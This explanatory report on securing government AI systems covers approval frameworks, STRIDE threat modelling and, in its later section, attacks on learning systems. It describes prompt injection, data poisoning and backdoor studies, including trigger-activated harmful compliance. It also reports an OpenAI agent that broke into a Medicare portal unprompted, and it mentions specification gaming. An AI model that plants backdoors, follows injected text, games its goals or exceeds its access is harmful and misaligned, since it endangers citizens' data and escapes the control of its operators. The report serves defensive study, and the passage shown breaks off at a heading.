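# Securing government AI systems and critical data infrastructure: threat modelling, risk assessment, minimum standards and incident response

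## What has to be protected, and what counts as assurance

Government AI security covers the AI systems that public bodies build, buy or use, and the records, networks and data centres behind them. Before a ministry lets such a system answer citizens or act on official records, somebody has to decide that it is secure enough. Agencies developed most of their methods for deciding this on payroll systems and tax databases, and have since had to adapt those methods to software that learns from data and sometimes acts on its own.

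Government AI systems are now ordinary public services. In September 2026 the US government opened America.gov, a portal that uses Google's AI to pull answers about benefits, forms, fees and deadlines from more than 29,000 official sources (Oberoi, *The US government now has an AI chatbot*, 2026). Singapore's government was testing its own chatbot in August and told the public that it would not replace helplines or officers (CNA, *Singapore government beta testing new chatbot to make official information more accessible*, 2026). South Korea plans to open a public AI service on 15 December that will help with taxation, among other things (AsiaOne, *South Korea to introduce public AI service on Dec 15, minister says*, 2026). *The Invisible Backbone*, an advocacy report by ARI, lists uses that are harder for the public to see, such as US agencies using AI to review drug applications and analyse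 patterns of border crossings.

### The parts of a government AI system

From here on, "national AI system" means any AI system that a public body builds, buys or uses in its work. This includes a model that a ministry rents from a foreign company, because the ministry is still responsible for what happens to the public's data. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), a draft guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), likewise addresses organisations that buy AI as well as those that build it.

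They also decline to define AI, and their examples run from large language models to search engines and old-fashioned expert systems. The *NCSC AI Cyber Security Risk Assessment* (2026), from Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre, defines it more narrowly, as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy, can adapt after deployment, and infers from its inputs how to generate outputs. A rule-based eligibility checker from the 1990s counts as AI under the American examples but arguably not under the Irish definition, so a department has to settle on a definition before it lists its AI systems. The project's web page, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, now uses "Super Intelligence" (SI), the term US federal agencies have applied to all AI since an executive order of 29 September 2026. The term does not indicate how capable a system is.

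The systems have much the same parts under any definition. The data consists of the examples used to train the model, the documents it searches, the records it looks up, and the logs it produces. The model itself consists largely of weights, the numbers set during training that determine its outputs. Prompts are the text the model receives, including standing instructions that the user normally doesn't see. Interfaces connect the system to people (a chat window) and to other software (an application programming interface, or API).

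Some systems also include AI agents, which use tools and credentials to carry out tasks with limited human supervision. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) describes an agent system as consisting of at least one generative model plus "scaffolding", the ordinary software that gives the model tools to act with. The scaffolding matters for security because it holds the permissions. A model on its own produces text, and a connector with a password is needed to turn that text into a database query.

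The last parts on the list are suppliers and hosting. Few governments train their own large models, and ARI points out that only a handful of companies build the models everyone else depends on, so a flaw in one model can spread to many services at once. ARI uses this to argue that the US should designate AI as critical infrastructure. That policy is contested, but the dependence exists whether or not the US adopts it. An AI asset is anything in the listed parts that needs protection. NCSC-IE's list of assets at risk also includes identity systems and working procedures.

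The critical data infrastructure behind an AI system consists of the datasets, registries, networks and data centres whose loss or corruption would stop essential public services. US law, as ARI quotes it, likewise defines critical infrastructure by the "debilitating impact" its loss would have on security, the economy or public health and safety. A chatbot that explains pensions can be offline for a week because people will telephone instead, but the register from which the state pays those pensions cannot. Much of the danger in government AI comes from connecting non-critical systems like the chatbot to critical ones like the register.

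### Confidentiality, integrity, availability

Security specialists have long sorted harm to computer systems under three goals. *The National AI Cybersecurity Readiness Metric* (2026), from Oxford's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre (GCSCC), calls these goals the traditional lens for viewing the impact of an attack.

Confidentiality means that only people entitled to information can access it. In July 2026 the agency that runs Australia's disability insurance scheme, NDIA (2026), announced that criminals had entered some participants' accounts through myGov, the national sign-in service. They had obtained the details they needed by phishing (sending messages that trick people into revealing them) and by talking other people into handing them over. A system that checks only credentials will admit anyone who has genuine ones, as these criminals did.

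Integrity means that data and behaviour stay correct, and that only authorised people change them. NCSC-IE gives the invented example of a tax authority that uses AI agents to sort filings and start follow-up actions. A criminal exploits a flaw in the platform that coordinates the agents, causing the agents to skip fraud checks, pay out false refunds and misclassify honest returns. The criminal also copies taxpayers' data, but even without that theft the authority would have wrong records and missing money.

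Availability means that the service works when people need it. Attackers can overload a system, and AI systems are vulnerable to this because each query can use a lot of computing power. Defenders may also shut a system down themselves. In another of NCSC-IE's hypothetical cases, a state-backed group tampers with a tool that helps doctors make diagnoses, and the affected systems are decommissioned, which disrupts care. Taking a compromised system offline protects confidentiality and integrity but sacrifices availability, so the people responsible for that decision will want to have considered it before an incident.

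### What counts as assurance

Security assurance is confidence, justified by evidence, that a system meets its security requirements. Officials do not have assurance if a system happens to be secure but they have no good reason to think so, or if their confidence rests only on a supplier's marketing.

NIST's glossary entry *Security Assurance* collects six slightly different definitions from official publications. One older version uses the phrase "measure of confidence", which makes assurance sound subjective. Most of the others refer to grounds, and the most useful defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence" that a specific claim has been or will be achieved. To meet this definition, someone has to write the claim down. "The tax portal is secure" is too vague to support with evidence, but "No taxpayer can open another taxpayer's return" can be supported by the design document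 that shows where the check happens, the results of testers who tried to get round it, and logs from live use.

Under another definition in the entry, a security goal is adequately met when the functions perform correctly, with enough protection against unintentional errors by users or software and enough resistance to deliberate attack. This definition also adds a fourth goal, accountability, to the usual three. Public bodies need accountability because a citizen who appeals a decision is entitled to ask who or what made it.

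NIST's *System Assurance* sets a very high standard, which is justified confidence that a system works as intended and is "free of exploitable vulnerabilities". This seems out of reach at present for systems built on language models. NCSC-IE notes that models cannot reliably tell legitimate instructions from malicious text in the data they process, and Megas and colleagues add that some weaknesses are inherent in the model or its training data. A department can still have good grounds for a narrower claim, such as that a manipulated model cannot reach the payments register, because that claim is about the software and permissions around the model, where older engineering methods still work.

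### From threat model to incident

Six terms recur in nearly every official framework. A threat model is a structured account of what is being protected, who might attack it and how, and what will be done about it. A risk assessment is a judgement of how likely each threat is and how much harm it would do, used to decide what to fix or accept. A control is a technical or organisational measure that lowers a risk, such as a password rule, a locked server room or a second signature on large payments. A baseline is the minimum set of controls expected of every organisation in a class. Residual risk is the risk that remains after the controls are in place and that a named person accepts. An incident is an event that harms, or seriously threatens, the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system or its data.

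For an online service that renews driving licences, for example, the threat model includes a fraudster who types in licence numbers one after another to collect home addresses. In the risk assessment, the agency rates this as likely, because the numbers run in sequence, and as serious, because some of the addresses belong to people in hiding. The baseline for public websites requires a limit on repeated attempts, but the assessment shows that this is too weak here, so the agency adds its own control, a code sent to the driver's phone. Somebody who steals the phone can still get in, and a named director signs to accept this residual risk. If thieves get in this way to the accounts of forty drivers in a month, the agency has an incident, and its staff use what they learn to update the threat model, which had listed phone theft as rare.

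Risk assessments have to be repeated more often for AI systems. NCSC-IE stresses that an AI system's behaviour can change after release, as suppliers update models and new data comes in, so an assessment that was accurate in March may be out of date by September.

Baselines also need to fit the type of system they protect. A control overlay does this by selecting and adapting controls from an existing catalogue. Megas and colleagues report that NIST is preparing overlays for generative AI, predictive AI and agents, drawn from its general catalogue for information systems.

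### Three questions that people confuse

Talk of "AI cyber risk" tends to run together three questions, and each has a different person responsible for the answer.

An attacker might target a government's AI system by planting false examples in its training data or by hiding instructions in a document that the system will later process. The system's operator and suppliers are responsible for defending it.

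Attackers can use AI against a government even when the systems they target contain no AI, so a department that bans every AI product from its offices is still exposed. In June 2026 the security agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States warned in a joint statement that "adversaries are already using AI to move faster and more effectively", as SBS's *'Literally terrifying'* reported. Megas and colleagues expect many such attacks to go undetected until defenders understand them better. The remedies are mostly those of general computer security, applied faster.

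NIST's January 2026 notice treats harm that an AI agent causes without being attacked as a separate category, alongside attacks on models and deliberately planted backdoors. Another version of the text describes models that may take actions harmful to security "even in the absence of adversarial inputs". NIST's main example is specification gaming, in which a system satisfies the letter of its goal in a way its designers did not intend. *RFC AI Agent Security*, a response to the notice by Princeton researchers, describes another cause. The same agent, given the same task under identical conditions, frequently produces different outcomes, so it can cause a security problem without pursuing any wrong goal. The researchers report systematic measurements, and if they are right, one successful test run is weak evidence about the next run.

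*Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that in June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent, asked to research medical spending, broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had reached patient-level records. Nobody had told the agent to break in, and nothing in the account suggests that anyone had tampered with it. The same event can fall under different questions depending on whose system one is responsible for. For OpenAI it was a failure of its own agent, while for the Australian government it was an intrusion into an ordinary web server, carried out by software instead of a criminal.

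Unexpected behaviour is not always a breach. NPR's *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites in misbehavior disclosure* (2026) reports that OpenAI agents interacted with US government websites in unplanned ways, but the company said the agents had accessed publicly available information and that it had found no sign of a compromise.

Official documents often use a different set of three categories. Megas and colleagues divide the field into securing AI, using AI for defence, and thwarting attacks that use AI, and GCSCC's scheme is similar. Neither has a separate category for agents that have not been attacked, although GCSCC's could cover some such cases because it counts "benign" disruption of an AI system as a compromise. A department that builds its checklist from these categories alone could easily miss cases like the Medicare one.

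### The benefits chatbot

The example from here on is a public chatbot run by a fictional Department of Benefits. It answers questions about who qualifies for which benefits, searches official documents, and can check the status of a claim for a signed-in user. It resembles America.gov, but can also look up claims.

| Part | In the benefits chatbot | Who runs it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 12,000 official pages and leaflets; the claims register; conversation logs kept for 90 days | The department, except for some pages that local councils edit |
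| Model | A general-purpose language model, not retrained by the department | A commercial supplier |
| Prompts | Standing instructions, plus the text assembled for each question | The department |
| Interfaces | A chat window that also accepts PDF letters; an API to the model | The department and the supplier |
| Agent functions | A document search tool and a claim look-up tool | A contractor |
| Hosting | The application and search index in a commercial cloud; the register in a government data centre | A cloud company and the department |

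A general question needs no sign-in and takes this route:

1. A visitor types a question, and may attach a letter.
2. The application searches its index of official documents and retrieves the passages that match best. A nightly job refreshes the index from the department's and councils' websites.
3. The application joins the standing instructions, the passages, the question and any attached letter into one prompt, and sends it to the supplier's model.
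4. The model returns an answer. The application displays it with links to the documents and stores the exchange in the log.

To ask about a claim, the visitor first signs in through the national identity service, which tells the application who they are. The model then outputs a request to use the look-up tool, with a claim number. The tool queries the register through a service account, a login for software rather than a person, which can read any claim. The tool returns the claim's status, the last payment and any missing documents. The application adds these details to the prompt, so they also go to the supplier, and the model writes the reply.

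Whether the chatbot is an agent depends on the definition. It fits the working definition given earlier because it uses tools and a credential without an official watching each step. NIST's notice, however, covers only systems that can make lasting changes outside themselves, and the chatbot's look-up tool can read the register but cannot write to it. The department plans to change that in the second year, when claimants will be able to report a new address or bank account through the chat window. Similarly, Oberoi reports that America.gov only provides information for now, with forms, applications and renewals planned from 2027.

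## How governments approved computer systems before AI

Before the Department of Benefits had a chatbot, claimants signed in to a web form to look up a claim or update their bank account number. Governments have approved systems like this for decades. They follow an administrative procedure that ends with an official's signature, and they use threat modelling to identify the risks the official accepts by signing.

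In the United States, federal agencies approve computer systems using the Risk Management Framework (RMF), which they follow to comply with FISMA, the federal law on information security. The 2018 edition, NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations*, is mandatory for federal bodies and optional for everyone else.

### The Risk Management Framework, step by step

The 2018 edition added a preparatory step, in which the agency assigns roles, decides how much risk it will tolerate, and identifies "common controls", which are protections that many systems share. If guards already protect the data centre, every system inside it inherits that protection, so the owner of the web form doesn't have to prove again that the guards exist.

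Six main steps follow. For the web form they would go roughly like this:

1. **Categorise.** The department works out how much harm would follow if the information leaked, became wrong or became unavailable. A day without the form is a nuisance. Wrong account numbers would leave people unable to pay their rent, so the department puts the form in a higher category than its public leaflets.
2. **Select.** Staff start from a baseline in NIST's general catalogue of controls and tailor it. They drop what doesn't apply and add what the risk assessment shows they need, such as a confirmation message whenever an account number changes.
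3. **Implement.** The contractor builds the controls and writes down how each one works in this particular system.
4. **Assess.** An assessor checks whether each control is in place, works as intended and produces the desired result. A control can pass some of these checks and fail others. The log of account changes may be switched on and complete, but if nobody reads it, it won't catch a thief.
5. **Authorise.** A senior official decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.
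6. **Monitor.** The department keeps checking the controls, records changes to the system and its surroundings, and reports to the official.

After the preparatory step, agencies may do the other steps out of order or repeat them, which suits teams that release software in small pieces. After a big change to the web form, the department would go back to whichever step the change affects.

### What the signature means

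The fifth step produces an authorisation to operate (ATO), granted by an authorising official. NIST's glossary entry *authorizing official* defines this person as someone with the authority to "formally assume responsibility" for running a system at an acceptable level of risk. The Aerospace Corporation, which publishes security requirements for space programmes, specifies that these officials must be federal employees, so a contractor may build and run a system but can't approve it.

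The official receives a package containing the security and privacy plans, the assessors' reports, an executive summary and a "plan of action and milestones", a list of known weaknesses with dates for fixing them. A representative may help analyse the package, but NIST does not let the official delegate the acceptance of risk.

By signing, the official states that the system's residual risk is tolerable given its purpose, not that the system is secure. NIST assumes that some risk will remain whatever the agency does. The official can refuse to sign, or can attach conditions and an expiry date. For the web form, an official might sign for two years on condition that the department starts telephoning claimants about changed accounts by June. The official also accepts risk on behalf of claimants, who do not sign, because the decision covers risk to individuals and other organisations.

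This process makes somebody answerable, but whether the official has good grounds for signing depends on the package's account of possible attacks, which comes largely from the threat model.

### Drawing the system and looking for threats

Microsoft's STRIDE is one of the best-known methods of threat modelling. It begins with a data-flow diagram, which has four kinds of element. External entities are people or other systems outside the system under study. Processes handle data, data stores hold it, and data flows carry it between the other elements. For the web form, the claimant and the national identity service are external entities, the web application is a process, the claims register and the log are data stores, and six data flows connect them.

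Analysts also mark trust boundaries on the diagram, which show where information passes between parts that deserve different amounts of trust. One runs between the claimant's browser and the web application, because anyone on the internet can send anything across it. Another runs between the application and the register. The receiving part needs to check any data that crosses a boundary.

The analyst then goes through the diagram looking for six kinds of threat, whose initials spell the method's name.

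| Category | What happens | Example on the web form |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Someone poses as a legitimate user or program | A thief signs in with a claimant's stolen password |
| Tampering | Someone alters data without permission | An attacker changes an account number on its way to the register |
| Repudiation | A user can deny having done something | A claimant changes accounts, collects the money and denies making the change, and there is no log to settle it |
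| Information disclosure | Someone sees private information | A visitor edits the claim number in the web address and opens a stranger's claim |
| Denial of service | Legitimate users can't get in | A flood of requests takes the form offline the day before payments |
| Elevation of privilege | Someone gains powers reserved for others | A claimant finds a page meant for staff and approves her own claim |

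Not every category applies to every element. *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, by Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, describes a version in which external entities are open to spoofing and repudiation; data flows and data stores to tampering, disclosure and denial of service; and processes to all six. Even the small web form therefore gives the analyst 34 combinations to consider: four for the two external entities, six for the application, six for the two stores and eighteen for the six flows.

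Each combination then leads to a checklist in the form of a tree. These threat trees are close relatives of attack trees, in which the analyst puts an attacker's goal at the top and the ways of reaching it underneath. A small one for the form might read:

- Send a claimant's payments to the attacker's account (either branch is enough)
  - Sign in as the claimant (either way works)
    - Trick the claimant into giving away the password
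    - Persuade the helpline to reset it
  - Change the record inside the register (needs both)
    - Obtain a staff login
    - Get past the weekly check on changed accounts

The department can use the difference between "either" and "both" to decide where to spend money. A reliable weekly check closes the second branch, even if staff logins leak, but the department has to deal with passwords *and* the helpline to close the first.

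Teams that find STRIDE too elaborate often use four questions instead. According to Tufts University's teaching material, Adam Shostack, who led threat modelling at Microsoft, introduced them in a book. A group of practitioners adopted them in 2020. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?* lists them. The first is "What are we working on?", which the diagram answers for the web form. The second is "What can go wrong?", which STRIDE and the trees help answer. The third, "What are we going to do about it?", leads to controls. The fourth, "Did we do a good enough job?", is much harder to answer than the others.

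### How well threat modelling works

Microsoft used STRIDE routinely on its products but never published figures on its effectiveness. Scandariato and colleagues sought such figures by observing 57 final-year master's students in computer science as they applied STRIDE to an online publishing platform for newspapers. The system was realistic, with about 50 pages of documentation. In the first two years of the study, 41 students in ten teams analysed the platform without security features. In the third year, 16 students in four teams analysed a version with sign-in and access rules.

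The students had three lectures and a four-hour laboratory session. Those in the first two years then had about ten days to finish at home. Two experts independently marked the reports from these students' ten teams and disagreed on fewer than 4% of the 260 threats. One expert marked the third year's reports. A reported threat counted as valid if it matched an entry in the method's catalogue, applied to the system and could realistically happen.

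| Measure | First two years | Third year |
|---|---|---|
| Valid threats found per hour of searching | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| Share of reported threats that were wrong | 19% | 24% |
| Share of applicable threats that teams missed | 64% | 69% |

The first figure falls to 0.9 an hour when the time spent writing up the threats is included. The false alarms are tolerable because a reviewer can discard them. The missed threats are more worrying, and the students didn't seem to realise how many they had missed. Most of the students found the method fairly easy. Teams that spent longer did not find more threats.

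Individual teams varied widely around these averages. One team found 53 valid threats and missed 2, while another found 8 and missed 52. A department that commissions a single threat model has little idea how many threats its team missed.

The students didn't necessarily miss 64% of the danger, because the experts counted entries in a catalogue and gave a trivial entry the same weight as a disastrous one. The figure also comes from students working on one system, and professionals might do better. But the students had more training than was normal at Microsoft, where most practitioners reportedly had two hours at most.

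The study also contains some evidence for STRIDE. Before the third-year teams used it, their teachers asked them to write security requirements for signing in, and all four teams assumed that some sign-in mechanism existed. After the analysis, they asked for passwords that are hard to guess, sessions that time out, and monitoring for repeated guessing. Scandariato and colleagues present this as a preliminary observation. There were only four teams and no comparison group, so a second look at the problem might have helped as much as STRIDE did.

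Practitioners still have little evidence for choosing a threat-modelling technique. Mbaka et al. (2022), in *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants*, repeated a different experiment, which compared analysing a diagram element by element with analysing it interaction by interaction. They measured productivity and precision, and describe earlier experimental results as inconclusive on some measures. Scandariato and colleagues cite an experiment with 63 students in which attack trees seemed to turn up more threats than a method based on written scenarios, but the experimenters did not check whether the threats were correct.

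Threat modelling probably helps people notice threats they would otherwise overlook. The list of threats it produces is best treated as a sample, though, and an authorising official who reads it as complete will be overconfident.

### Approval of a system that has since changed

The most common complaint about authorisation is that it takes too long and that its description of the system is out of date by the time anyone signs. ATARC's *cATO Working Group* (2024) summarises a round table of government and industry technologists, where participants said that approval often takes six months or longer. *AI in Action*, from CMS, the US agency that runs public health insurance, describes staff going through the same compliance records repeatedly because different systems share a component, although common controls are meant to prevent this repetition.

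*Outpaced*, a policy brief on military software (Carroll, 2026), argues that the delay is itself a security problem, because repairs must wait for approval like everything else. It quotes a former intelligence officer who believed that civilians had died while critical software fixes were "sitting on the shelf". It also notes that an authorisation covers people and procedures as well as software, so the same program needs a new authorisation when another unit uses it for another purpose. Reauthorisation is defensible in principle, because a tool that is safe in one setting can be unsafe in another, but it multiplies the paperwork.

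It is hard to say how slow the process is. Carroll searched public and internal government repositories for data on approval times and found no benchmarks. The six-month figure comes from practitioners' accounts, and people measure approval time from different start and end points.

Accounts also differ on why approvals are slow. 18F (2018), then the US government's in-house software team, cut its own approvals from more than six months to under one month by using a dedicated team and keeping systems small. Officials from NIST, the White House budget office and the agriculture department, whose remarks MeriTalk reported, likewise blamed mostly culture and procedure. If they are right, agencies could go faster under the existing rules. Carroll is less hopeful because more than a decade of reform has not removed the problem. She thinks the legal authorities and incentives behind the process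 have to change too. The 18F result still shows that approval need not take six months, at least for small systems whose builders care about speed.

In September 2025 the Department of War (2025), as the administration now calls the Department of Defense, announced a framework built around automation and constant monitoring to replace the RMF, which it described as "overly reliant on static checklists". NIST still maintains the RMF, and in June 2026 it released *Security, Privacy, and C-SCRM Risk Management Plans*, new guidance on security plans that is tied to the RMF's steps.

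### Continuous monitoring, and what auditors found

The usual response to the complaint is continuous monitoring, in which the agency constantly collects evidence from vulnerability scans, configuration checks and logs instead of inspecting the system every few years. The RMF already provides for this. Under what NIST calls ongoing authorisation, the official may drop the authorisation's expiry date and review fresh evidence at set intervals, provided the monitoring is "sufficiently robust and mature". The official remains accountable and must decide at each review whether the risk is still acceptable.

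FedRAMP is the programme through which US agencies share security assessments of cloud services. Its 20x initiative requires cloud companies to produce security measurements automatically, in a form that software can check, and the government hopes to cut approval times by up to half. Bennet (2026) reported in *New FedRAMP 20x Launched to Provide Better Cloud Certification* that the programme finalised the rules in June 2026.

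Automatic evidence helps only if someone acts on it. *Cybersecurity* (2026), from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, examined eight cloud systems at four federal agencies. The agencies had fully carried out continuous monitoring for three of them. Most agencies had a monitoring plan but did not always review the reports that the cloud companies sent them. The sample is small, and GAO warns against generalising from it. But GAO also found monitoring gaps when it examined four other agencies in 2023, so the problem is unlikely to be confined to these few.

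British auditors found weaknesses at a more basic level. Under the UK government's GovAssure scheme, independent reviewers assess departments' important systems. By August 2024 they had examined 58 critical systems and found significant gaps. The National Audit Office's *Government cyber resilience* (2025) reports that several fundamental controls were at low levels of maturity, including asset management (knowing what equipment and software one has), monitoring, and planning for incidents. Departments were also running at least 228 "legacy" systems, which are old and hard to maintain, and the government did not know how vulnerable these were. About 28% of them had a red rating, which means that problems are both likely and serious, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Scores of Critical UK Government IT Systems Have Major Security Holes*.

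Staff shortages explain much of this. In 2023-24 one in three government cyber security posts was vacant or filled temporarily, according to the audit office's accompanying release, *Cyber threat to UK government is severe and advancing quickly*. In several departments more than half of the posts were vacant. Britain does not use the American RMF, so these figures don't show how well that framework works. They do suggest that a better approval procedure would not have been enough, because a department that doesn't know what systems it has can't put them through any procedure. They also support the case for independent assessment, since outside reviewers documented the gaps.

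### Two assumptions that AI strains

NIST designed the Risk Management Framework (RMF) to be "technology neutral", and wrote in 2018 that agencies could apply it to any type of information system without modifying the process. Cloud services and weapons would need different controls but follow the same steps. This is partly true of AI. An agency can categorise a chatbot, choose controls for it and ask an official to authorise it, and NIST's planned control overlays for AI rely on this. But the techniques that supply the evidence rest on assumptions about how software behaves, which may not hold for AI. Van Landuyt and Joosen (2021) note in *A descriptive study of assumptions in STRIDE security threat modeling* that analysts tend to leave their assumptions unwritten, which makes them easy to carry over to a system where they no longer hold.

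One assumption is that a system's behaviour stays fixed until somebody changes it. An assessor who sees the web form refuse to open a stranger's claim can expect it to refuse the next day too, unless a programmer has altered it, in which case there should be a record. This was never perfectly true of complicated software, but it was true enough for one good test to remain useful for months. It does not hold for language models, because their answers vary between runs and their suppliers update them. NIST warned as early as 2018 that changes by outside providers "can be difficult to detect". An assessor might find that the chatbot protects other people's claims in 997 trials out of 1,000. The traditional report allows only "satisfied" or "other than satisfied", so someone would have to decide which finding that result supports.

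The other assumption is that code and data are separate. On a data-flow diagram, processes act on the data that stores and flows hold. If a claimant types "pay this claim twice" into the surname box of the web form, the department's system records those words as a surname. Attackers have found ways round this separation, most famously by typing database commands into such boxes. Programmers can reliably prevent this attack by sending the program's command and the surname to the database separately, so that the database never treats the surname as a command.

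The benefits chatbot, by contrast, mixes instructions and documents in a single prompt, and the model cannot reliably separate them. A local council's web page would appear on the diagram as a data store, so an analyst using the STRIDE table would check whether someone could alter it, read it or make it unavailable. For data stores, the table does not cover the possibility that the chatbot could follow text on the page as instructions. An experienced analyst might still think of this when considering elevation of privilege in the application, but the students' catalogue of threat trees would not have helped, because it predates language models.

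## Attacks on learning systems, and a worked threat model, 2013 to 2025

Long before language models, researchers found that an attacker can make a model misbehave through what it learns or reads, at first in simple systems like spam filters. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), traces this research back to 1988. The field grew quickly after 2013, when two groups independently showed how to calculate small changes to an input that make a neural network misclassify it. Five types of attack cover most of what a government department needs to know, and they differ mainly in what the attacker has to control.

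### Five types of attack

Evasion means altering an input so that a trained model produces the wrong output. The attacker only needs to be able to submit inputs. Knowing the model's weights helps the attacker calculate which changes will work, but attackers who see only the model's answers can often succeed in fewer than 1,000 tries. The attack compromises the system's integrity because the system produces the output the attacker wants.

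Identity checks are an obvious target in government. Several US state workforce agencies used a face recognition service called ID.me, which found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020. People wore masks, used deepfakes or held up pictures of somebody else to claim pandemic unemployment benefits. Prosecutors later said a New Jersey man had used wigs to get fake driving licences past the same service as part of a $2.5 million fraud. None of this required any mathematics, and neither did the attacks on a commercial phishing detector that researchers studied, where attackers mostly cropped, masked or blurred images. Developers can make a model more resistant by training it on doctored examples labelled with the right answers, though this usually makes it somewhat less accurate on ordinary inputs. Many other defences have failed, including 13 that a single research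 team got round.

Data poisoning happens earlier, while the model is learning. The attacker needs to control some of the training examples, and the usual result is again a loss of integrity, or of availability if the model becomes useless. Ordinary tests tend to miss a kind of poisoning called a backdoor, because the model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger that the attacker chose. The best-documented real cases involve systems that kept learning from the public after release. Microsoft withdrew its Tay chatbot in 2016 after less than a day of contact with Twitter users, and at about the same time attackers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's spam filter. A dishonest supplier can instead tamper with the model directly.

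In model extraction, the attacker sends a model many queries and uses the answers to work out its parameters or to build another model that behaves much the same. This breaches the model's confidentiality. It is often a step towards an evasion attack, which the attacker can plan by studying a good copy in private. If a department rents its model, extraction is mainly the supplier's problem, but attackers also target the department's standing instructions to the model. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which a small set of fixed queries recovered more than 60% of the prompts for certain models and datasets. A department should probably write its instructions on the assumption that they will become public, and keep passwords and fraud rules out of them.

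Model inversion uses a model's outputs to infer information about its training data. The attacker must be able to query the model and often must already know something about the person concerned. In the narrow sense, inversion recovers something like a typical example of a category, not an actual record. Two related attacks can do more damage to confidentiality. Membership inference establishes whether a particular person's record was in the training set, which reveals a diagnosis if everyone in the set had the same rare disease. Training-data extraction gets a language model to repeat text it has memorised, such as email addresses and phone numbers.

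The most rigorous defence against these privacy attacks is differential privacy, which limits how much one person's record can affect the result. Take two datasets, *D* and *D′*, that differ only in one person's record. A training method *M* has differential privacy with parameter ε if, for every set of possible outcomes *S*,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*].

With ε = 0.1, including someone's record can make an outcome at most about 11% more likely, so an attacker learns very little about that person. Small values of ε reduce accuracy, and organisations often choose large ones. The 2020 US census release used ε = 19.61, which could make an outcome roughly 330 million times more likely and so formally guarantees almost no privacy. The real protection may be much better, because the formula covers the worst case. Vassilev and colleagues recommend that developers attack their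 own models to measure how much leaks.

Prompt injection gets a model to treat text from an untrusted source as an instruction. In the direct form, the attacker types the text into the chat. In the indirect form, the attacker puts it in a web page, email or document that the system will read later, and doesn't need access to the system itself. The victim of an indirect attack is usually an innocent user. Injection can compromise confidentiality, integrity or availability. Researchers have got models to leak private data from connected sources, to summarise documents falsely, and to waste time on pointless tasks. One document planted in a search index can be enough for an attack to succeed. Developers have only partial defences, so Vassilev and colleagues advise designers to assume that injection will sometimes succeed.

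### Two experiments on poisoning

Most early papers on poisoning assumed that the attacker could already change the training data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examined whether an outsider could do so. Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and each new user downloads the images from those addresses. If a domain's registration lapses, someone else can buy it and replace the images. The team looked for lapsed domains in ten datasets and priced them. An attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of the images in each dataset for less than $60 a year.

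They then bought some of these domains, served no pictures from them, and counted the visitors who requested any. Over six months they recorded more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

To test how much damage a small share of replaced pictures could do, researchers swapped 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025% of the total, in their own copy of a dataset of about 400 million captioned pictures, then trained an image model on it. The attack succeeded 60% of the time when the aim was to make the model misclassify a chosen picture, and more than 90% of the time when the aim was to get a picture flagged as unsafe.

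The study also examined Wikipedia, where editors undo most vandalism quickly. But developers train on periodic snapshots, which keep any vandalism present when they are taken. From records of past edits, Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker who timed edits well could get malicious text into the snapshot for 6.5% of English articles. Estimates for other languages ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, and 22 of the 35 they examined were easier to poison than English. Governments that serve speakers of smaller languages have more reason to worry, since datasets for those languages tend to rely more heavily on Wikipedia.

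The study does not show that anyone has carried out such an attack. The team poisoned no live dataset, edited no articles, and found no sign of earlier attacks in the two datasets they searched. Their Wikipedia figure does not account for defences such as blocking suspicious users. The model they trained classified images, so the success rates do not apply to chatbots.

After the team warned them, the maintainers of six datasets fixed some of the weaknesses by publishing cryptographic hashes, which are fingerprints that reveal any change to a file. However, in one dataset, 2.9 million of the original 3.3 million images were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their hashes. A user who enforced the hashes would have to discard the other 1.8 million, most of them presumably harmless.

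Carlini and colleagues had shown how an attacker could get poisoned data into a training set. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured how many poisoned documents it takes to compromise a language model. The researchers, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They trained the bigger models on more text, as developers normally do, up to 260 billion tokens (words or fragments of words) for the largest. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set, meant to teach the model to produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared.

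The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The team measured gibberish by perplexity, which is roughly how unpredictable a text is. A rise of 50 meant the text had visibly broken down, and by the end of training the rises exceeded 200.

Researchers had assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed share of the training data, which would make larger models harder to poison. One earlier experiment poisoned 0.1% of the data. At that rate, the 13-billion-parameter model would require about 155,000 poisoned documents of the length used in this study, but 250 were enough.

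The pattern also held for fine-tuning, which is extra training that adapts a finished model to a particular job. The researchers trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. When they increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000, the number of poisoned examples still largely determined whether the attack worked. A department is more likely to commission fine-tuning than to train a model from scratch, so this result may matter more to it than the main one.

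Souly and colleagues trained models to produce gibberish, which is easy to teach and easy to notice. They did not test whether their backdoors survive the safety training that suppliers apply before release, or whether subtler behaviour, such as an agent leaking records only in certain circumstances, takes more poisoned documents. When they continued training one model on clean text, its backdoor slowly weakened. Their largest model was also far smaller than the leading commercial ones. Even so, the finding means that departments can't count on the size of the training data to protect a big model. A department that rents such a model can't inspect the data, so it is safer to plan for a backdoor and limit what the model could do if one were triggered.

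### From findings to shared lists

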